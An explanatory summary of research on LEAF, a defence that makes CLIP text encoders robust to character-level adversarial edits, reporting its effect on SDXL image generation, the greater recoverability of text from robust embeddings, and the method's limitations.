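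Image generators use only CLIP's text encoder, so LEAF works there without FARE. In SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with two CLIP text encoders, adding LEAF made the generated pictures match the original captions better than the original SDXL's did whenever the attack changed at least one character. In the five examples shown, each with two changed characters, the original SDXL produced unrelated pictures for two captions. With LEAF, all five pictures resembled the intended scene, though one had the wrong number of objects.

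A robust text encoder's embeddings also reveal more about the text they encode. An optimisation method recovered 46.4% of a caption's words from the embedding alone with the robust ViT-L/14, and 34.4% with the original. The paper presents this as better interpretability, but it could be a privacy risk for anyone who stores embeddings of private text.

LEAF doesn't help LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's image encoder. It also doesn't train against attacks that replace whole words, because these often change the text's meaning. Its evaluation doesn't include attacks that alter an image and its text together. If one attack turns the image's embedding by 10 degrees and another turns the text's embedding by 8, the angle between them can change by up to 18 degrees, so a pair that withstands either attack alone may fail under both.
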